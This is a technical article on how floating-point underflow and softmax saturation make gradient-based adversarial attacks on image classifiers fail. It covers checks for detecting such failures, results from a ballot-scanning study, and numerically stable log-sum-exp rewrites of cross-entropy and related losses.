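Many cross-entropy functions take logits and apply softmax internally. If the model already ends in a softmax layer, the loss applies softmax a second time, to numbers between 0 and 1. For the logits (20, 0), the first softmax returns 1 and 2.06 × 10⁻⁹ in float32. The second turns these into 0.731 and 0.269, so the loss is 0.313 if the first class is correct.

Neither that loss nor its gradient with respect to the first softmax's output (−0.269 and +0.269) is close to zero. But backpropagating through the first softmax reduces the gradient to 0 and 1.1 × 10⁻⁹. The loss cannot fall below 0.313 with two classes, and with ten it lies between about 1.46 and 2.46, so a check for losses near zero would miss the problem.

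The extra softmax weakens targeted attacks most. When an attack tries to raise the second class from the logits (20, 0), ordinary cross-entropy gives gradient entries very close to 1 and −1. The extra softmax shrinks the target's entry to about 3 × 10⁻⁹ in magnitude, even in exact arithmetic, and rounding also turns the other class's entry into zero.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which re-examines published defences, describes one that computed a combined prediction, took its logarithm and passed the result to a softmax. The attack's cross-entropy loss then took another logarithm. The paper calls this "exceptionally numerically unstable" and suspects it caused the defence's gradient problems. The defence's reported accuracy was nearly 40% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same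 uniform grey, so no classifier could really be that robust.

Mathematically, the added logarithm and softmax only normalize their input v, because the exponential in the softmax cancels the logarithm and leaves v divided by its sum. In floating point, the logarithm turns a combined prediction of (1, 0) into (0, −∞), and the softmax correctly turns it back into (1, 0). But the backward pass multiplies the softmax derivative, which is zero, by the derivative of the logarithm at zero, which is infinite, and returns NaN.

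## Detecting a numerical failure in an evaluation

An evaluator can detect most numerical failures with little extra computation. The fastest checks record a few numbers during an attack that has to run anyway. Others need one pass over the test set or a few extra attacks, and the slowest repeat the whole evaluation at higher precision or one image at a time. Each check misses some failures, so passing one does not rule out a failure.

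### Zeros, NaNs and infinities

At every step of the attack, the code should count the images whose gradient is exactly zero. Without momentum or added noise, the attack never changes an image whose gradient is zero from the start, so it has not tested that image. The code should check for zero using the gradient's largest absolute entry rather than its Euclidean norm, because squaring an entry below about 10⁻²³ gives zero in float32.

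A zero gradient can come from the loss or from the model. For example, a model that rounds its input to a few brightness levels has a zero derivative almost everywhere. To find out which is responsible, an evaluator can skip the loss and start backpropagation at the logits, with +1 for the runner-up and −1 for the true class. If the gradient at the pixels is now nonzero, the loss was the problem; if it is still zero, some layer of the model is blocking the gradient.

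The share of zero entries in the gradients is also informative, even when few gradients are entirely zero. Croce and Hein measured it on the neural level sets model, whose logit gaps run into the thousands. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 steps of PGD and divided the logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000, which changes no prediction. With the original logits, almost every gradient entry was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits alone made the robustness estimate much more accurate. Such a large effect from rescaling is strong evidence of underflow, although with more than two classes the division also changes the relative weights of the wrong classes in the loss.

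Yu and Xu instead counted zeros in the perturbation, which is the total change the attack makes to the image. In their float16 tests, measured accuracy tended to be higher when the share of zeros was higher. This count is easier to add to existing code but harder to interpret, because a pixel can also end up unchanged if its steps cancelled out, or if it was already black and the attack tried to darken it.

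To detect a gradient that has lost only its true-class entry, the evaluator has to check the gradient with respect to the logits, whose entries should sum to zero for cross-entropy. If their sum is as large as the largest entry, the image is past the absorption threshold. Counting zeros misses this failure because every pixel can still have a nonzero gradient.

The same pass can count NaN and infinite values in the logits, the loss and the gradient. A count of zero gradients misses these values because neither equals zero. NaNs can inflate robust accuracy when the software treats the sign of NaN as zero, but they can also reduce it. If a NaN reaches the pixels, all the logits become NaN too, and the prediction depends on how the library ranks them. If the library always returns the first class, the evaluation counts images of that class as robust and all others as successfully attacked, even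 though the attack found no adversarial examples.

An infinite loss is a particular problem for APGD, which keeps the point with the highest loss so far. If an overflow makes the loss infinite at a correctly classified point, no later point can replace it. Finding no NaNs or infinities is only weak evidence that the arithmetic works, since underflow produces neither. The count of NaNs and infinities also has to come before any code that replaces NaN with zero or clamps the probabilities.

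### The logit gap against the thresholds

Computing Δ takes one forward pass per test image and no gradients. A histogram of Δ shows how many images start beyond each threshold. In float32, the true-class entry of the gradient becomes zero when Δ exceeds 16.64. The whole gradient becomes zero above 87.34 if the hardware flushes subnormal numbers to zero, or above 103.28 if it keeps them.

Of the three CIFAR-10 defences whose gaps Yu and Xu measured, only hypersphere embedding is safe in every number format. Its gaps are all below 1, so the top class never has a probability above 73%. TRADES has gaps from about 2 to 10, which are safe in float32, but the larger ones exceed the absorption thresholds of bfloat16 (5.55) and float16 (7.62). Neural level sets have gaps of roughly 5,000 to 25,000, at least six times the underflow threshold of float64.

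An evaluation can still be correct when an image's gap exceeds a threshold, as with TRADES, whose results are nearly equal in float16, float32 and float64. The images with the largest gaps may be the ones that no attack within the budget can break, so a damaged gradient would not change the result.

The histogram is also easy to get wrong. If the model ends in a softmax layer, its outputs lie between 0 and 1, and an evaluator who mistakes them for logits will see only gaps below 1, just as for hypersphere embedding. Checking whether the outputs sum to 1 exposes this mistake. For a hand-written softmax, the size of the logits matters as well as the gap, because the exponentials of 90 and 89 overflow float32 even though the logits differ by only 1. For a targeted attack on cross-entropy, the relevant gap is between the largest logit and the target's, which can be much greater than Δ.

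### Raising the perturbation budget

Repeating the attack at larger budgets takes more compute, but the correct result at the largest budget is known in advance. With a budget of 255/255, an attacker can turn any image into any other, so the true robust accuracy is zero for every classifier that predicts more than one class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) recommends plotting accuracy against the budget and extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy is still above zero at 255/255, the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

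A steep fall in the curve of accuracy against perturbation budget is not enough, because the curve has to reach zero. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* examines a defence with an impossible accuracy of nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, yet the paper proposing that defence cited the curve's steep fall as evidence against gradient masking.

True robust accuracy also cannot rise with the perturbation budget, because every change allowed under a small budget is allowed under a larger one. Measured accuracy may rise slightly even when the attack works properly, for example because of different random starts or a step size that grows with the budget. An evaluator can remove these small rises by carrying over every adversarial example from the smaller budgets, but should check the uncorrected curve first, since a large rise is a sign that the attack's search is broken.

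An attack can pass this check and still overestimate robustness at the budget of interest. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), a study of gradient masking, includes a network labelled "Gradient Clipping". PGD reduced its accuracy to 11.5% at 8/255, 4% at 16/255 and zero with an unlimited budget. This curve looks ordinary, but AutoAttack reduced the accuracy to zero at 8/255.

### The ballot classifiers

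The ballot study by Mahmood and colleagues shows how these checks work together on undefended models. The images are 40-by-50-pixel scans of the bubbles that voters fill in. One training set, Gray-B, contains 35,429 blank bubbles and 7,250 filled ones. The other, Gray-C, adds 423,703 artificial "swatches", random patterns close to the threshold at which an optical scanner reads a bubble as filled rather than blank.

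Mahmood and colleagues trained six kinds of model on each set. The simplest was a linear support vector machine (SVM) with 2,001 parameters. Three were convolutional networks: VGG-16, ResNet-20 and a small one called SimpleCNN. The last two, CaiT and Twins, were vision transformers with more than 55 million parameters each.

They counted zero gradients for the SVM, SimpleCNN and ResNet-20 during a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031 and a step size of 0.00155. The attack used 500 filled and 500 blank bubbles that the model classified correctly. In a separate experiment, they attacked all six models with APGD at budgets from 4/255 to 255/255, once with cross-entropy and once with the margin loss. The table combines results from both experiments.

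| Model and training set | Images with a zero gradient at the first step (of 1,000) | Robust accuracy at 255/255, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy at 255/255, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, Gray-B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SVM, Gray-C | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-B | 500 | 50.0% | 0% |
| SimpleCNN, Gray-C | 498 | 50.0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-B | 1,000 | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, Gray-C | 179 | 64.4% | 0% |

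For SimpleCNN and for the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B, the number of zero gradients predicts the final accuracy almost exactly. The images that the attack could not change at its first step were apparently the only ones still classified correctly under an unlimited budget. All of SimpleCNN's zero gradients came from filled bubbles, which explains why its accuracy stops falling at one half.

The ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C fits this pattern under plain PGD but not under APGD. Plain PGD left accuracy at 16.6% at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255, close to the 17.9% of images with a zero gradient. APGD is normally the stronger attack, but it did far worse here, as expected if the computed loss is zero at most points, because APGD then cannot detect progress. At 32/255 and 64/255, its results (64.7% and 64.5%) were close to those of the single-step attack FGSM (65.2% and 64.2%), so APGD may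 have gained little after its first large step. However, the results of APGD and FGSM differ much more at the smallest and largest budgets, so this can only be part of the explanation.

The full curves for ResNet-20 show what the choice of loss did at each budget.

| Budget | Gray-B, cross-entropy | Gray-B, margin loss | Gray-C, cross-entropy | Gray-C, margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
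| 8/255 | 100% | 100% | 30.4% | 0% |
| 16/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 92.1% | 64.7% | 0% |
| 64/255 | 100% | 50.0% | 64.5% | 0% |
| 255/255 | 100% | 0% | 64.4% | 0% |

Both cross-entropy curves fail the budget check, one because it is flat and the other because it rises. At the realistic budget of 8/255, the cross-entropy attack did nothing to the model trained on Gray-B, but its result still agrees with that of the working attack. For the model trained on Gray-C, the same kind of failure at that budget hid a complete lack of robustness. A zero gradient shows that the attack is useless, and a better attack is needed to tell whether the model is robust.

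A check that stopped at a budget of 64/255 would miss the numerical failure in VGG-16 trained on Gray-C. Up to that budget, accuracy was nearly identical under the two losses and fell to zero under both. At 255/255, accuracy under cross-entropy jumped to 45.3%, even though the adversarial examples from 64/255 were still valid at the larger budget.

For the SVM, the two losses agreed at every budget, and for CaiT they never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points. The result for Twins, trained on Gray-C, is more worrying because the budget check does not detect the problem. At 4/255, accuracy was 24.3% under cross-entropy and 1.1% under the margin loss, an overestimate of 23 points, but the cross-entropy curve still falls smoothly to zero. From 8/255 onwards, accuracy was zero under both losses. With two classes the losses are equivalent in exact arithmetic, so rounding is the likely cause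 here too, although Mahmood and colleagues did not count zero gradients for this model.

The zero count also missed extreme logit gaps in SimpleCNN trained on Gray-B. None of the 500 blank bubbles had a zero gradient, but the average probability of the wrong class was only 1.4 × 10⁻²¹. Even if one image at one of the 20 steps accounted for the whole average, its logit gap would be more than 38. All 500 images were therefore far beyond the absorption threshold, and a standard float32 implementation of cross-entropy would have lost the true-class entry for every one.

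Mahmood and colleagues compared two similar swatches by hand. Swatch A, with logits of 49.218 and −48.582, had a zero gradient. Swatch B, with logits of 18.516 and −18.059, had a nonzero gradient, and they treat it as the healthy case. But the gap between its logits is 36.6, so in float32 it also keeps only the wrong-class half of its gradient. This may have done little harm. The two logits are nearly equal and opposite, which suggests that they tend to move in opposite directions, and most of the gradient's signs would then still be correct.

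The FGSM result on the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-B is hard to reconcile with the zero counts. With cross-entropy, FGSM left 92.4% accuracy at 32/255, 50% at 64/255 and zero at 255/255, almost the same as APGD with the margin loss. FGSM takes a single step along the first gradient, so if that gradient had been zero for all 1,000 images, as in the PGD experiment, FGSM could not have changed any of them. Some detail of the computation must have differed between the two experiments.

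Lee and Chandrakasan reported gradient masking in models without a defence five years before Mahmood and colleagues, who believed they were the first to observe it. The later study, on ballots, adds a direct count of the zero gradients and a setting in which small errors in robust accuracy matter. Mahmood and colleagues calculate that an attack that succeeds on only 10% of bubbles could shift a close race by 2.5 percentage points, if every ballot carries the attack and 12% of voters leave that race blank.

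### Higher precision and smaller batches

Repeating an attack in float64 is the most direct test for rounding errors. An evaluator can first compute the gradient in both formats for the same images and count the pixels where its sign differs. This needs only one extra forward and backward pass and, unlike counting zeros in the gradient, also detects entries with the wrong sign.

For a particular model, such a count can also test Yu and Xu's view that relative errors in the gradient make cross-entropy attacks fail. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) takes up this idea. If the float32 and float64 gradients have the same signs everywhere, rounding in the gradient cannot explain why an ℓ∞ attack fails.

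On recent Nvidia hardware, a full comparison needs three runs: float32 with TF32, float32 without it, and float64. The second run separates the effect of TF32 from the effect of float32 itself. PyTorch has separate switches for matrix multiplications (`torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_tf32`) and convolutions (`torch.backends.cudnn.allow_tf32`), and both have to be off for this run. Mahmood and colleagues report that turning TF32 off made training about ten times slower, but evaluators can limit this run to a sample of the images. A few repeats with different random seeds show how much the accuracy varies when the precision stays the same.

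Mahmood and colleagues did not test float64, but the logits of swatch A show roughly what would have happened. In float32, the probability of its wrong class, exp(−97.8) or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, is nonzero only on a device that keeps subnormals. A quick check is to divide 10⁻³⁰ by 10¹² in float32 on the same device as the attack. A result of zero means the device discards subnormals.

Float64 can represent 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, so the gradient of swatch A would no longer be zero. But a gap of 97.8 is still well above the float64 absorption threshold of 36.74, so the true-class entry and the computed loss would both remain zero. Plain PGD would start to move the image, while APGD would still register no progress because the loss would not change. An evaluator who repeated only the APGD attack in float64 might find little change and wrongly conclude that the arithmetic was fine.

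If moving to float64 leaves the accuracy unchanged, either rounding never mattered, as for the TRADES model, or the logits are too large even for float64, as for neural level sets. The histogram of logit gaps shows which is the case. If the gaps are very large, the evaluator can divide the logits by a constant or switch to a loss without exponentials.

Attacking one image at a time tests whether averaging the loss over the batch makes small gradients underflow. It is usually the slowest check, because it gives up the GPU's parallelism. Swatch A's wrong-class probability, for example, is about 240 times the smallest positive float32 number. On a device that keeps subnormals, the corresponding gradient entry therefore stays nonzero after division by a batch size of 256 but becomes zero at 512.

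Summing the loss over the batch instead of averaging it tests the same thing as running single images and requires no extra computation. The single-image run is still useful for checking whether someone has left the model in training mode, which is an unrelated mistake. In training mode, batch normalization makes each prediction depend on the other images in the batch, so the results change with the batch size even when the loss is a sum.

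### What the published checklists catch

Researchers have published several lists of warning signs that cover all kinds of gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) lists five signs that a model's gradients are misleading. It groups numerical instability with non-differentiable layers under the name "shattered gradients". The researchers examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

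The longer checklist by Carlini and colleagues includes versions of all five signs and adds tests of whether the attack has converged. They warn that the list is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good evaluation. The table shows the results of the main checks when the loss gradient is exactly zero.

| What a sound evaluation should show | Does a zero gradient raise an alarm? |
|---|---|
| Success rises with the budget | Yes, because the curve stays flat |
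| An attack with an unlimited budget always succeeds | Yes |
| Gradient-based attacks beat gradient-free ones | Usually, if the gradient-free attack does not rely on cross-entropy values |
| Random sampling finds nothing that the attack missed | Rarely at small budgets |
| Iterative attacks beat single-step ones | Not reliably, because neither moves the image |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | No |

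The convergence test is the most misleading check for this kind of failure, because an attack that never moves gives the same result after 20 steps as after 20,000 and so appears to have converged.

Comparison with gradient-free attacks is much more useful. On a small CIFAR-10 network without regularization, Lee and Chandrakasan found that an attack without access to the gradients was stronger than one with full access. But many gradient-free attacks estimate the gradient from small changes in the loss. If the computed cross-entropy is zero at every nearby point, these changes are all zero. Attacks that use only the predicted class avoid this problem, as do transfer attacks, which create adversarial examples on a different model.

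In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) turned such advice into six automatic tests. Two of them respond to zero gradients. The first flags an image if its gradient is zero or if computing the gradient causes an error. The other runs an attack with no limit on the perturbation size and flags the image if the attack fails.

Both tests flagged defensive distillation, an early defence whose training method makes the softmax output extremely confident. The model kept 95% accuracy on 100 MNIST images under the original attack and 99% under APGD with cross-entropy. Accuracy fell to 1% when Pintor and colleagues changed the original attack to use the logits directly, and to zero under APGD with the DLR loss.

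Two of the other tests can malfunction on this kind of model. One measures how much the loss varies around an image, relative to its value at the image. The other measures how much the loss improves in the last ten steps, relative to its whole range during the attack. If the computed loss is zero throughout, both formulas divide zero by zero and return NaN. Since a comparison with NaN is always false, the tests don't flag a problem unless the code handles this case separately.

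A gradient that is tiny but not zero can also stop an attack without triggering the first test. Pintor and colleagues re-examined a defence that had been evaluated using PGD without gradient normalization, so small gradients produced correspondingly small steps. The defence's accuracy was 77% under that attack, but 1% when the steps were normalized and their number doubled. The first test had detected no problem with the original attack, but the test without a budget had flagged eight of the ten images examined.

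An attack with no limit on perturbation size can fail even when the arithmetic is sound. Pintor and colleagues ran the same test on six published robust models, using APGD with cross-entropy and with the DLR loss. The test flagged two to five of the ten images for five of the models, and all ten for the sixth. None of these models had zero gradients, and the DLR loss contains no exponentials, so the attack's search was probably getting stuck.

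Pintor and colleagues compute the zero-gradient test on only ten images to save time. Ten images are enough for distillation, where the problem affects nearly every image, but not for a failure that affects only some of them. If 5% of the images have a zero gradient, a random sample of ten contains none of them about 60% of the time. Even for the ResNet-20 trained on Gray-C, with 17.9% affected, the chance of missing them all is 14%. Counting zero gradients on the full test set during the attack avoids this risk and adds almost no computation.

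## Rewriting the loss with log-sum-exp

If a program rounds a probability to 0 or 1 before taking its logarithm, it loses information the attack needs. Most losses can instead be computed directly from the logits, without computing the probability. The main tool for this is the log-sum-exp function, but the order of the operations around it also matters.

### The shifted formula

For any number a,

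LSE(z) = log Σ_i exp(z_i) = log( exp(a) Σ_i exp(z_i − a) ) = a + log Σ_i exp(z_i − a)

Programs set a to the largest logit, M. Every exponent z_i − M is then zero or negative, so every exponential lies between 0 and 1, and the one for the largest logit is exactly 1. With K classes, the sum lies between 1 and K. No exponential can overflow, and the program never takes the logarithm of zero. The same limits on the sum give

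M ≤ LSE(z) ≤ M + log K

so for ten classes the LSE exceeds the largest logit by at most 2.30.

Blanchard, Higham and Higham (2020), in *Accurately Computing the Log-Sum-Exp and Softmax Functions*, the journal version of their 2019 preprint, recommend leaving the largest term out of the sum. In pseudocode, with an added check for a list that contains only −∞:

```
lse(v):
    k = index of the largest entry of v
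    M = v[k]
    if M == -infinity: return -infinity
    s = sum of exp(v[i] - M) over all i except k
    return M + log1p(s)
```

The function log1p(s) computes log(1 + s) without first adding s to 1. Higham (2021) explains in *What Is the Log-Sum-Exp Function* that it stays accurate when s is so small that the addition would lose digits. For s = 2 × 10⁻⁹ in float32, log(1 + s) returns 0 and log1p(s) returns 2 × 10⁻⁹.

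The last line of the pseudocode can lose this accuracy again. If M is 20, adding 2 × 10⁻⁹ to it gives exactly 20. Blanchard and colleagues expect log1p to improve the LSE itself mainly when M is close to −s, so that the two terms nearly cancel. It improves a loss much more often, because a loss usually subtracts a logit of about the same size as M. The program can keep the small term by subtracting that logit from M before adding log1p(s).

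An exponential in the shifted sum can still underflow. Blanchard and colleagues call this harmless, which is correct for the value of the LSE because the lost term is negligible when added to 1. But the same exponential, divided by 1 + s, is the gradient entry for its class, so losing it can make an attack fail.

### Error bounds

Blanchard and colleagues bound the relative error of each formula as a multiple of the unit roundoff u, leaving out terms of order u². The bounds assume that nothing overflows or underflows.

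| Formula | Bound on the relative error, in units of u |
|---|---|
| LSE, unshifted | 1 + (K + 1) / abs(LSE) |
| LSE, shifted | abs(LSE + K − z_min) / abs(LSE) |
| Softmax, unshifted | K + 3 |
| Softmax, shifted | K + 2 + 2(z_max − z_min) |
| Softmax as exp(z_j − LSE), unshifted LSE | K + 2 + abs(LSE) + max abs(z_j − LSE) |
| Softmax as exp(z_j − LSE), shifted LSE | 1 + max abs(z_j − LSE) + abs(LSE + K − z_min) |

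The paper writes the bound for the shifted LSE with an equals sign, but the derivation gives an upper limit. For the logits (20, 0, −5), the LSE is almost 20, so its error bounds are 1.2u without the shift and 1.4u with it. The bound for the shifted softmax is 55u, or about 3 × 10⁻⁶ in float32.

In practice, the shift reduces accuracy very little, even when the logits are far apart. The terms in z_max − z_min then contain large factors, but each factor multiplies an exponential that is tiny because the logits are far apart. The analysis does not support the 2020 warning by Guo and colleagues that a shift by a could reduce accuracy by a factor of up to exp(a).

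If the largest logit M is negative, the shifted formula adds two numbers of opposite sign, which may cancel. Higham reports that the result is reliable anyway. The logarithm is at most log K, so serious cancellation requires M to lie between −log K and 0, and there the absolute error is still only a small multiple of u. The relative error can be large, but only because the LSE is close to zero.

The bounds give no information once K reaches about 1/u, which is 2,048 in float16. Suppose 10,000 classes have equal logits and a program adds their exponentials one at a time in float16. The sum stops growing at 2,048 because 2,049 rounds back to 2,048, so the computed logarithm is about 7.62 instead of 9.21. Accumulating the sum in float32 avoids this problem. For less extreme cases, Blanchard and colleagues cite a result that replaces K in the bounds with a small multiple of √K, with high probability,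 if rounding errors behave like random ones.

They also tested the formulas in simulated float16 arithmetic on real logits, which came from a small convolutional network they trained on MNIST digits. The logits of the 2,500 validation images ranged from about −19 to 20. The unshifted LSE overflowed on 475 images and the shifted LSE on none. On 92% of the remaining 2,025 images, the two formulas had identical errors. In simulated bfloat16, nothing overflowed and the accuracy was much the same. *Formally Verified Rounding Errors of the Logarithm Sum Exponential* (Bonnot, 2024) later analyzed the errors using formal verification.

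The last two rows of the table cover the shortcut exp(z_j − LSE), which avoids the division in softmax. Blanchard and colleagues found it in SciPy 1.4.1 and two MATLAB toolboxes, and they advise against it because its errors are usually larger. Higham (2021) gives the same advice in *What Is the Softmax Function*.

The shortcut loses accuracy when logits are large. For logits (20,000, 19,999), the LSE is 20,000.31326, but float32 numbers of this size are about 0.002 apart, so it is rounded to 20,000.3125. The shortcut then returns probabilities of 0.7316 and 0.2691, which add up to 1.0008 instead of 1. The shifted softmax subtracts 20,000 from both logits before exponentiating, and its relative error is around 10⁻⁷.

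None of these bounds guarantees an accurate gradient for cross-entropy, because computing the gradient requires p_y − 1. For the logits (20, 0), an error of two parts in a billion in p_y becomes an error of 100% in p_y − 1. Blanchard and colleagues note that computing 1 + s is safe in softmax because a small s has little influence on the result. But when s is small, p_y − 1 is approximately −s, so the rounding error in 1 + s matters for the gradient.

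### Common loss terms from the logits

**The log-probability of a class** is its logit minus the LSE:

log p_y = log exp(z_y) − log Σ_i exp(z_i) = z_y − LSE(z)

```
log_p(z, y):
    return z[y] - lse(z)
```

Kloberdanz and colleagues list the log-sum-exp rewrite among their solutions for unstable code and prove the shifted version, although their first printed definition applies the logarithm only to the numerator. The rewrite fixes the numerical failure in the targeted attack on the logits (110, 0), where the loss was infinite and the gradient was NaN. The target's log-probability is now 0 − 110 = −110, and the entries of the loss gradient are very close to 1 and −1.

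The function log_p has the same weakness as the LSE because it adds a small number to a large one and then subtracts the large one. For the logits (1000, 988), the exact cross-entropy of the first class is 6.1 × 10⁻⁶. The float32 numbers nearest 1,000 are about 6 × 10⁻⁵ away, so the computed LSE is exactly 1,000 and the loss is zero. This happens even though the logits differ by only 12, which is below the absorption threshold of 16.64. The zero affects APGD because it compares loss values. Computing M − z_y first and then adding log1p(s) preserves the small loss.

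**The log of the largest probability** measures the model's confidence. It is max z − LSE(z), and the largest logit cancels algebraically:

```
log_max_p(z):
    s = sum of exp(z[i] - max(z)), leaving out one largest entry
    return -log1p(s)
```

**The log of one minus a probability** uses the fact that the other classes share what is left:

log(1 − p_j) = log( Σ_{k≠j} exp(z_k) / Σ_k exp(z_k) ) = LSE over k≠j − LSE(z)

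```
log_not_p(z, j):
    w = copy of z with w[j] = -infinity
    return lse(w) - lse(z)
```

MART, an adversarial training method, and some language-model losses contain terms of the form log(1 − p), where p is the softmax probability of a class. For the first class with logits (20, 0), direct computation in float32 rounds p to 1 and returns log(0) = −∞. The log-sum-exp form returns 0 − 20 = −20, which is correct to seven digits.

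Setting the excluded logit to −∞ works because exp(−∞) is exactly 0, both in the sum and in the backward pass. Other approaches are less reliable. Multiplying the logit by zero leaves the class in the sum, where it contributes exp(0) = 1 before the shift. Computing the full sum and then subtracting exp(z_j) loses significant digits to cancellation. Replacing the logit with a large negative constant such as −10,000 works for most models, but if a model has logit gaps in the thousands, the remaining logits could all lie below the constant, and the excluded class would dominate the sum.

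**The log of one minus the largest wrong-class probability** follows from the same formula once the program knows which wrong class is the most likely:

```
log_not_best_wrong(z, y):
    w = copy of z with w[y] = -infinity
    j = index of the largest entry of w
    return log_not_p(z, j)
```

The program has to choose j by comparing logits, because several probabilities may have underflowed to zero. The rewrite matters most after an attack has succeeded. For example, if the logits are (0, 20, −5) and the first class is the true one, the second class's probability rounds to exactly 1 in float32. The direct formula then returns −∞, while the rewrite returns −19.993.

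Sometimes a program has only a log-probability ℓ = log p and needs 1 − p. The function expm1(x) computes exp(x) − 1 accurately for small x, so the program can compute 1 − p as −expm1(ℓ). For ℓ = −10⁻⁹, float32 rounds exp(ℓ) to 1, so subtracting it from 1 gives 0, while −expm1(ℓ) gives 10⁻⁹. To compute log(1 − p) accurately, the program can use log(−expm1(ℓ)) when p is above one half and log1p(−exp(ℓ)) when it is below. Neither formula can recover digits lost in an earlier step. If ℓ was computed as z_j − LSE(z) and rounded to 0, the computed log(1 − p) is still −∞.

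### Averaged ensembles

An ensemble of R models often averages its members' probabilities. The logarithm of the average looks as if it required the probabilities themselves, but it does not:

log( (1/R) Σ_r p_y^(r) ) = LSE over r of log p_y^(r) − log R

```
log_mean_p(members, y):
    v = list of log_p(z, y) for the logits z of each member
    return lse(v) - log(number of members)
```

The rewrite uses the general identity that the logarithm of a sum is the LSE of the logarithms of its terms. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) presents this as the counterpart of the rule that the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

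Suppose a targeted attack aims for the second class, and two ensemble members have the logits (110, 0) and (120, 0). Both target probabilities underflow to zero in float32, so the logarithm of their average is −∞. The log-sum-exp form combines the log-probabilities, −110 and −120, into −110.69. Its gradient is an average of the members' gradients, weighted by each member's share of the total target probability. Here almost all the weight goes to the first member, which is closer to predicting the target class.

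This identity also applies to an average over inputs, with inputs in place of ensemble members. *TwinTURBO* (Quétant, Molchanov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025), on fine-tuning with few labels, includes a loss that contains the logarithm of a softmax output averaged over many inputs. The paper states that the log-sum-exp expansion cannot compute this term efficiently and that the term can therefore be unstable. However, the identity gives the term using one log-probability per input and a final LSE.

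They replaced the term with binary cross-entropy, which raised accuracy by a further 2% on SVHN house numbers with 1,000 labelled images. They attribute this to greater stability, but the gain may equally come from the new objective, since they did not test a stable version of the old one.

Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) worried in *Strength in Numbers* that the softmax inside each ensemble member could saturate and mask gradients. Their best model was an ensemble of four wide residual networks for CIFAR-10, adversarially trained as a single unit. To avoid the softmax, they attacked it using the average of the members' margin losses, which left a robust accuracy of 49.7%. They then combined the same networks into a second ensemble by averaging logits instead of probabilities. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% on clean images to 48.7% under attack.

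The two results are close, which suggests that saturation did not cause the attack to miss much. Neither attack is fully conclusive, though, because the average of the members' margins can be inconsistent with the ensemble's decision, and the ensemble that averages logits is a different classifier. With the LSE over members, they could have attacked the original ensemble through its own predictions. For an untargeted attack, however, log_mean_p alone is not enough, because if every member is certain of the true class, its value is finite but its gradient is still close to zero.

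### The log-odds loss

The same limit applies to a single model. Stable cross-entropy no longer overflows or takes the logarithm of zero, but its gradient still shrinks like exp(−Δ) and is subject to absorption. The earlier thresholds already include the shift, so they apply unchanged to the standard library functions.

Dividing the probability of all the wrong classes by that of the true class removes the shrinking factor. The log-odds loss is the logarithm of this ratio:

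L = log( (1 − p_y) / p_y ) = log(1 − p_y) − log p_y

Substituting the two rewrites for these terms makes LSE(z) cancel:

L = LSE over i≠y − z_y

```
log_odds(z, y):
    w = copy of z with w[y] = -infinity
    return lse(w) - z[y]
```

Its gradient with respect to the logits is

∂L/∂z_i = −1 for i = y, and p_i / (1 − p_y) for i ≠ y

The wrong-class entries are the softmax over the wrong classes alone, so they add up to 1. The true-class entry is always −1, however confident the model is.

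The loss and its relation to cross-entropy come from *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), which calls it the soft logit margin loss. Their training method estimates how far each image is from the decision boundary and trains the model at that distance. They first used the margin loss but found its gradients unstable, because the gradient jumps whenever a different wrong class gets the largest logit. Replacing the maximum with an LSE smooths out the jump and makes the loss depend on the logits of all the wrong classes.

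Ding and colleagues also bound the difference between the two losses:

L − log(K − 1) ≤ margin loss ≤ L

With two classes, the LSE has a single term and L equals the margin loss. With ten classes, L can be up to 2.20 higher than the margin loss, and with 1,000 classes up to 6.91 higher. A negative L therefore guarantees that the model classifies the input correctly. L can be positive even when the attack has failed, so an evaluation still has to check the predicted class.

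Cross-entropy is a function of L alone:

−log p_y = log( 1 + (1 − p_y)/p_y ) = log(1 + exp(L))

The derivative of log(1 + exp(L)) is exp(L)/(1 + exp(L)), which equals 1 − p_y. By the chain rule,

∇(cross-entropy) = (1 − p_y) ∇L

Ding and colleagues prove this proportionality for gradients with respect to both the input and the weights. The tiny quantity that causes trouble in float32 is a common factor of every gradient entry, so cross-entropy's numerical problem is separate from the direction of its gradient.

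The logits (20, 0, −5), where the first class is the true one, show the difference. The float32 column for cross-entropy applies to a library function that uses the shift and computes p_y − 1 directly.

| Quantity | Cross-entropy, exact | Cross-entropy, float32 | Log-odds loss, float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 2.075 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | −19.993 |
| Entry for z_1 (true class) | −2.075 × 10⁻⁹ | 0 | −1 |
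| Entry for z_2 | 2.061 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.061 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.99331 |
| Entry for z_3 | 1.389 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.389 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.00669 |

Multiplying the last column's gradient by 1 − p_y = 2.075 × 10⁻⁹ gives the exact cross-entropy gradient. If brightening a pixel changes the three logits at rates of 2, 1.5 and −1, its log-odds gradient is −2 + 1.490 − 0.007 = −0.517, so the attack darkens it. The exact cross-entropy gradient has the same sign, at −1.07 × 10⁻⁹. In float32, the true-class term is missing from the cross-entropy gradient, so the result is +3.08 × 10⁻⁹ and the attack brightens the pixel.

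If the first logit rises from 20 to 200, every entry of the float32 cross-entropy gradient is zero. The log-odds gradient does not change, because it depends only on the differences between the wrong logits.

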